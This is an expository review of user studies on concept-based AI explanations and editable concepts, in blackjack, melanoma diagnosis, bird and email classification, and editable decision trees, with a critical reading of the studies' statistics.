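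In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested 104 people, mostly university staff and students, on blackjack. A model suggested each move, and the researchers counted how often players chose the best move according to a strategy guide. The concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's cards. Half the players had an accurate model. The other half had a model that was trained on cards whose aces and sevens looked different and that got 96% of concepts right but only 81% of moves.

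Within each half, players saw the suggested move alone, the move with concepts, the move with editable concepts, or all of these with maps of the image regions the model had used. Adding fixed concepts to the suggested move raised players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the inaccurate one. The combined gain had a p value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, which allows only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.08. With 13 players in each group, this is weak evidence.

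Doctors have tested the melanoma system, mentioned earlier, that learned from dermatologists' explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained the system's network to detect characteristics such as grey patterns. A fixed rule then diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two characteristics that indicate it. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on ordinary moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for a plain classifier trained without the explanations. Each figure has a margin of error of more than five points either way, so training on explanations had no clear effect on the accuracy of the model's decisions.

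The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose the same images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis and explanation in the third. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%. Seeing the diagnosis improved accuracy significantly, but adding the explanation raised it by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Between the last two rounds, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

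A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the model's diagnosis and later with its explanations too. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), equivalent to less than half an image per dermatologist. The researchers suggest that the result differed because participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, the model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about.

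Practice could also have contributed. Every dermatologist saw the explanations in the later round, and no comparison group saw the diagnosis without explanations in both rounds. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors are unlikely to remember individual images after a few weeks, but they could have become better at the task or more used to working with the model.

The follow-up model also had a different, parallel architecture, which predicted the diagnosis and the characteristics through separate outputs. The characteristics shown to the dermatologists therefore didn't determine the diagnosis. If the characteristics did help them, this is an example of Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. On images from the training sources, this model scored 86.5% and a plain classifier 83.6%. On images from a separate clinic, it scored 76.9% and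 the plain classifier 77.1%.

Results for other kinds of explanation are also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians, only six of which used concepts. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. In some of the studies with mixed results, explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. The count of improvements probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared a model and its explanation with no model at all, and the model's answer alone could have produced the gain in those studies.

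### Adding the power to edit

In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). The others edited with some skill. Participants changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that disagreed with the label and 5% of those that agreed with it, compared with 22% and 9% for emails.

On the sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they had edited at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When the researchers left out everyone who never edited, accuracy in the sparrow group that could edit concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the decision (p = 0.049).

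This last comparison has a self-selection problem. The researchers removed the less engaged people from one group but not the other, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. People who choose to click on concepts may also look more carefully at the birds. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't fully explain the gain because the same exclusion didn't produce a similar gain with emails.

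Their supplementary results weaken that argument. With emails, the editable group's odds of a right answer were 1.65 times those of the unaided group before the exclusion and 2.04 times after it. People who edited evidently did better than people who didn't, even though editing an email made no difference to accuracy on that email. This would be expected if the people who edited were simply more careful. Even after the exclusion, the editable group did not differ significantly from the decision-only group (p = 0.26).

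A fairer test of editing compares everyone who could edit the concepts with everyone who saw the same concepts but couldn't edit them. Those groups scored 83% and 82% on sparrows, and both scored 83% on emails. If the ability to edit made no difference to people who never used it, the one-point gap on sparrows would mean a gain of about 1.5 points for the 65% who edited. The paper concludes that the interactive component is particularly helpful, but its randomised comparisons give little support for that.

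Furby and colleagues found similar reluctance to edit. Seven of 12 dermatology experts changed a concept when diagnosing ten skin images, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could make changes did so. Many of those who made changes were exploring rather than correcting. The researchers counted a change as a correction if the person moved the concept only once and set it close to 0 or 1. By that standard, 48 of the experts' 93 changes and 83 of the players' 243 were corrections.

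The experts who made changes were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Among the players who had the feature, accuracy didn't differ significantly between those who used it and those who didn't (p = 0.195). The paper's summary table lists the players who made changes as slightly less accurate, while the text describes them as more accurate. The subgroup figures match the text, so the table's two labels may be swapped.

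Editing did bring the blackjack players into closer agreement with the model. The published percentages imply that players edited concepts on 60 moves, and that their own choice matched the model's original suggestion on 46 of these and its final suggestion on 50. The researchers use agreement as a measure of trust and warn that the increase may reflect too much trust. But a player can also create agreement by editing concepts until the model suggests the move she already prefers, and then there is no reason to expect her decision to improve.

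The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they changed a concept and 82% of the images where they didn't. Since the model was right on 70% of the images, Furby and colleagues take this to mean that changing concepts helped experts trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. It is at least as likely that experts changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis, since doubt gives them more reason to inspect the concepts.

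Bogani and colleagues criticise this earlier work. The groups were small, and blackjack is not a typical use of concept bottleneck models. Players also had to adjust yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the dealer's cards are worth 10, with sliders whose middle positions have no clear meaning. No group played without support throughout. All players played their first game without the model, averaging 74.4%, but later scores may partly reflect practice. The experiment with dermatology experts gave everyone editable concepts, so it can't separate the effects of the diagnosis, the concepts and the editing.

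### Confidence and trust

Explanations affected the melanoma clinicians' confidence and trust more consistently than how well they diagnosed. Chanda and colleagues report that in the 2024 study, adding explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the model's decisions by 17.52%. Both increases were statistically significant.

The average ratings changed much less. On a scale from 1 to 10, the published averages imply that confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The larger percentages probably come from calculating a percentage change for each image and then averaging the results, which gives extra weight to increases from low ratings. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average rating stays at 3, but the average percentage change is +25%.

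In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age in three stages, with explanations added in the last. Their confidence rose across the stages, but the explanations didn't significantly change their trust in the model or reliance on it. The researchers suggest that clinicians who found the explanations unhelpful may have been more confident at the end simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

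Trusting a model more is useful only when the model is right. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians agreed with the model 77.1% of the time without explanations and 79.5% with them. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.126), but explanations that made people accept more errors could cancel out their own benefits.

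In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, editable concepts raised confidence only in the sparrow experiment, from a median of 3 without support to 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups that saw the model's output. However, people who had edited concepts gave lower ratings than the decision-only group on one of the eight trust items, which was whether the system could outperform a novice. Their median on a seven-point scale was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails and 4 instead of 5 for sparrows. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same item was lower in both experiments, but self-selection affects this comparison too. Some loss of trust may also be appropriate, since these people had looked closely at a model that was wrong in a fifth of cases.

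### Why better concepts may not improve the decision

Correcting a concept can improve the model's decision only if the decision depends on that concept. The email model of Bogani and colleagues detected only about 5 of the 67 test emails that encouraged the reader to open an attachment, yet it classified 92.3% of all test emails correctly. Giving its decision layer the labelled value of every concept raised accuracy only to about 93%. Perfect corrections would therefore have had almost no effect on accuracy across ordinary emails, although they might matter more in the experiment, which included extra cases that the model got wrong.

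In a study by Furby and colleagues, experts' changes generally made a skin model's concepts more accurate or left their accuracy unchanged. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and the diagnoses mostly didn't become more accurate. The researchers conclude that the model and the experts relied on different concepts. Correcting a concept may have no effect on the diagnosis if the model gives that concept little weight.

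People also miss errors and introduce new ones. Suppose 12 of the 60 concepts a participant sees over ten cases are wrong. At the rates measured for emails, she would fix two or three and change about four that were already right. At the rates for sparrows, she would fix four and wrongly change two or three. Editing would therefore make the email concepts less accurate and the bird concepts more accurate. However, some of the email "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts themselves, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email ones.

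Better concepts can also change decisions without any editing, because people use them to judge whether the model is reliable. Bogani and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of sparrows that the model had classified correctly. As the number of wrong concepts increased, people who couldn't edit the concepts tended to reject the right answer more often, but people who could edit them didn't (p = 0.042 for the difference between the groups). Each photograph had at most two wrong concepts, and the trend among people who couldn't edit was not significant on its own. Still, editing may be useful partly because it lets people see that a mistaken concept doesn't change the answer.

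Experts sometimes disagree about which concepts apply, which makes it unclear what a better concept prediction would be. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics that different clinicians chose for the same image, using a score of 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical choices. Two clinicians who each chose two characteristics and had one in common would score 0.5. The average score was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the model. The model therefore agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another, but in both cases the overlap was too low to suggest a shared standard.

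Such a model can also reproduce one annotator's habits. A dermatologist who labelled the training images had chosen "melanoma simulator" for most of the ordinary moles, and this became the model's most common explanation for a mole. Many of the clinicians in the study disagreed with that explanation. When the clinicians and the model both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians tended to trust the model more if its reasons overlapped with theirs, but this was not true for moles.

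### The conditions under which concepts helped

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and when people are willing to interact with the model. The sparrow experiment met the first two conditions better than the email one. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers about emails but 12% of those about sparrows.

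The two experiments differed in both how familiar the task was and how objective the concepts were, so they can't show which difference mattered. Testing that would require, for example, an unfamiliar task with vague concepts. The email task was also artificial. The researchers had removed senders' addresses and company names, which people normally use to spot fraud, so participants may have needed the model more than they would at work.

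Fraud analysts such as JOEL's resemble the email participants more than the birdwatchers, because they know the task and work with concepts that are open to interpretation, such as "suspicious customer". The sparrow results are therefore a poor guide to what analysts would gain from correctable concepts.

Clinicians' experience had no consistent effect on how much they benefited from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, those with more experience of examining skin with a dermatoscope benefited slightly more. The 2025 study found no such relationship, but it measured experience by years as a dermatologist rather than by how often participants used a dermatoscope.

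Editing may also work better when the user is the authority on the concepts. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommends documents based on a list of the user's interests. When users edited the list, recommendations became 20 to 47% more accurate. Users can reliably judge their own interests, but someone editing "striped chest" may misread the photograph. In another study they cite, people who could direct an image model's attention to particular regions did no better (72.7% of answers right) than people who saw fixed predictions (73.6%).

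### Corrections that the model did not keep

None of these experiments on birds, emails, blackjack or skin images tested human teaching. Participants' edits were all test-time corrections, and clinicians in the melanoma studies couldn't edit the characteristics at all. In the first round of the 2024 study, clinicians chose characteristics themselves, but the researchers used these choices only to measure agreement with the model.

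In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which edits do change the model. It presents a neural network's reasoning as a decision tree. The user can rewrite the tree's rules, and the system converts them into an equivalent network. It can then adjust the user's thresholds or reorganise the rules to make them more accurate. In a study with 43 participants, people who could edit the rules understood the model better than people who could only read them, and the resulting model matched their own knowledge more closely. The system's automatic help reduced the number of edits and the time they took.

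These are rules about measured attributes, such as the size of a house, rather than concepts that a network has to recognise. A model that agrees more with its user is also not necessarily more accurate. Before building the system, Chen and colleagues asked 14 students to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning, even though the suggested rules were more accurate. One participant said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. If a system learned permanently from such edits, it could become easier to understand but worse at predicting the outcome.
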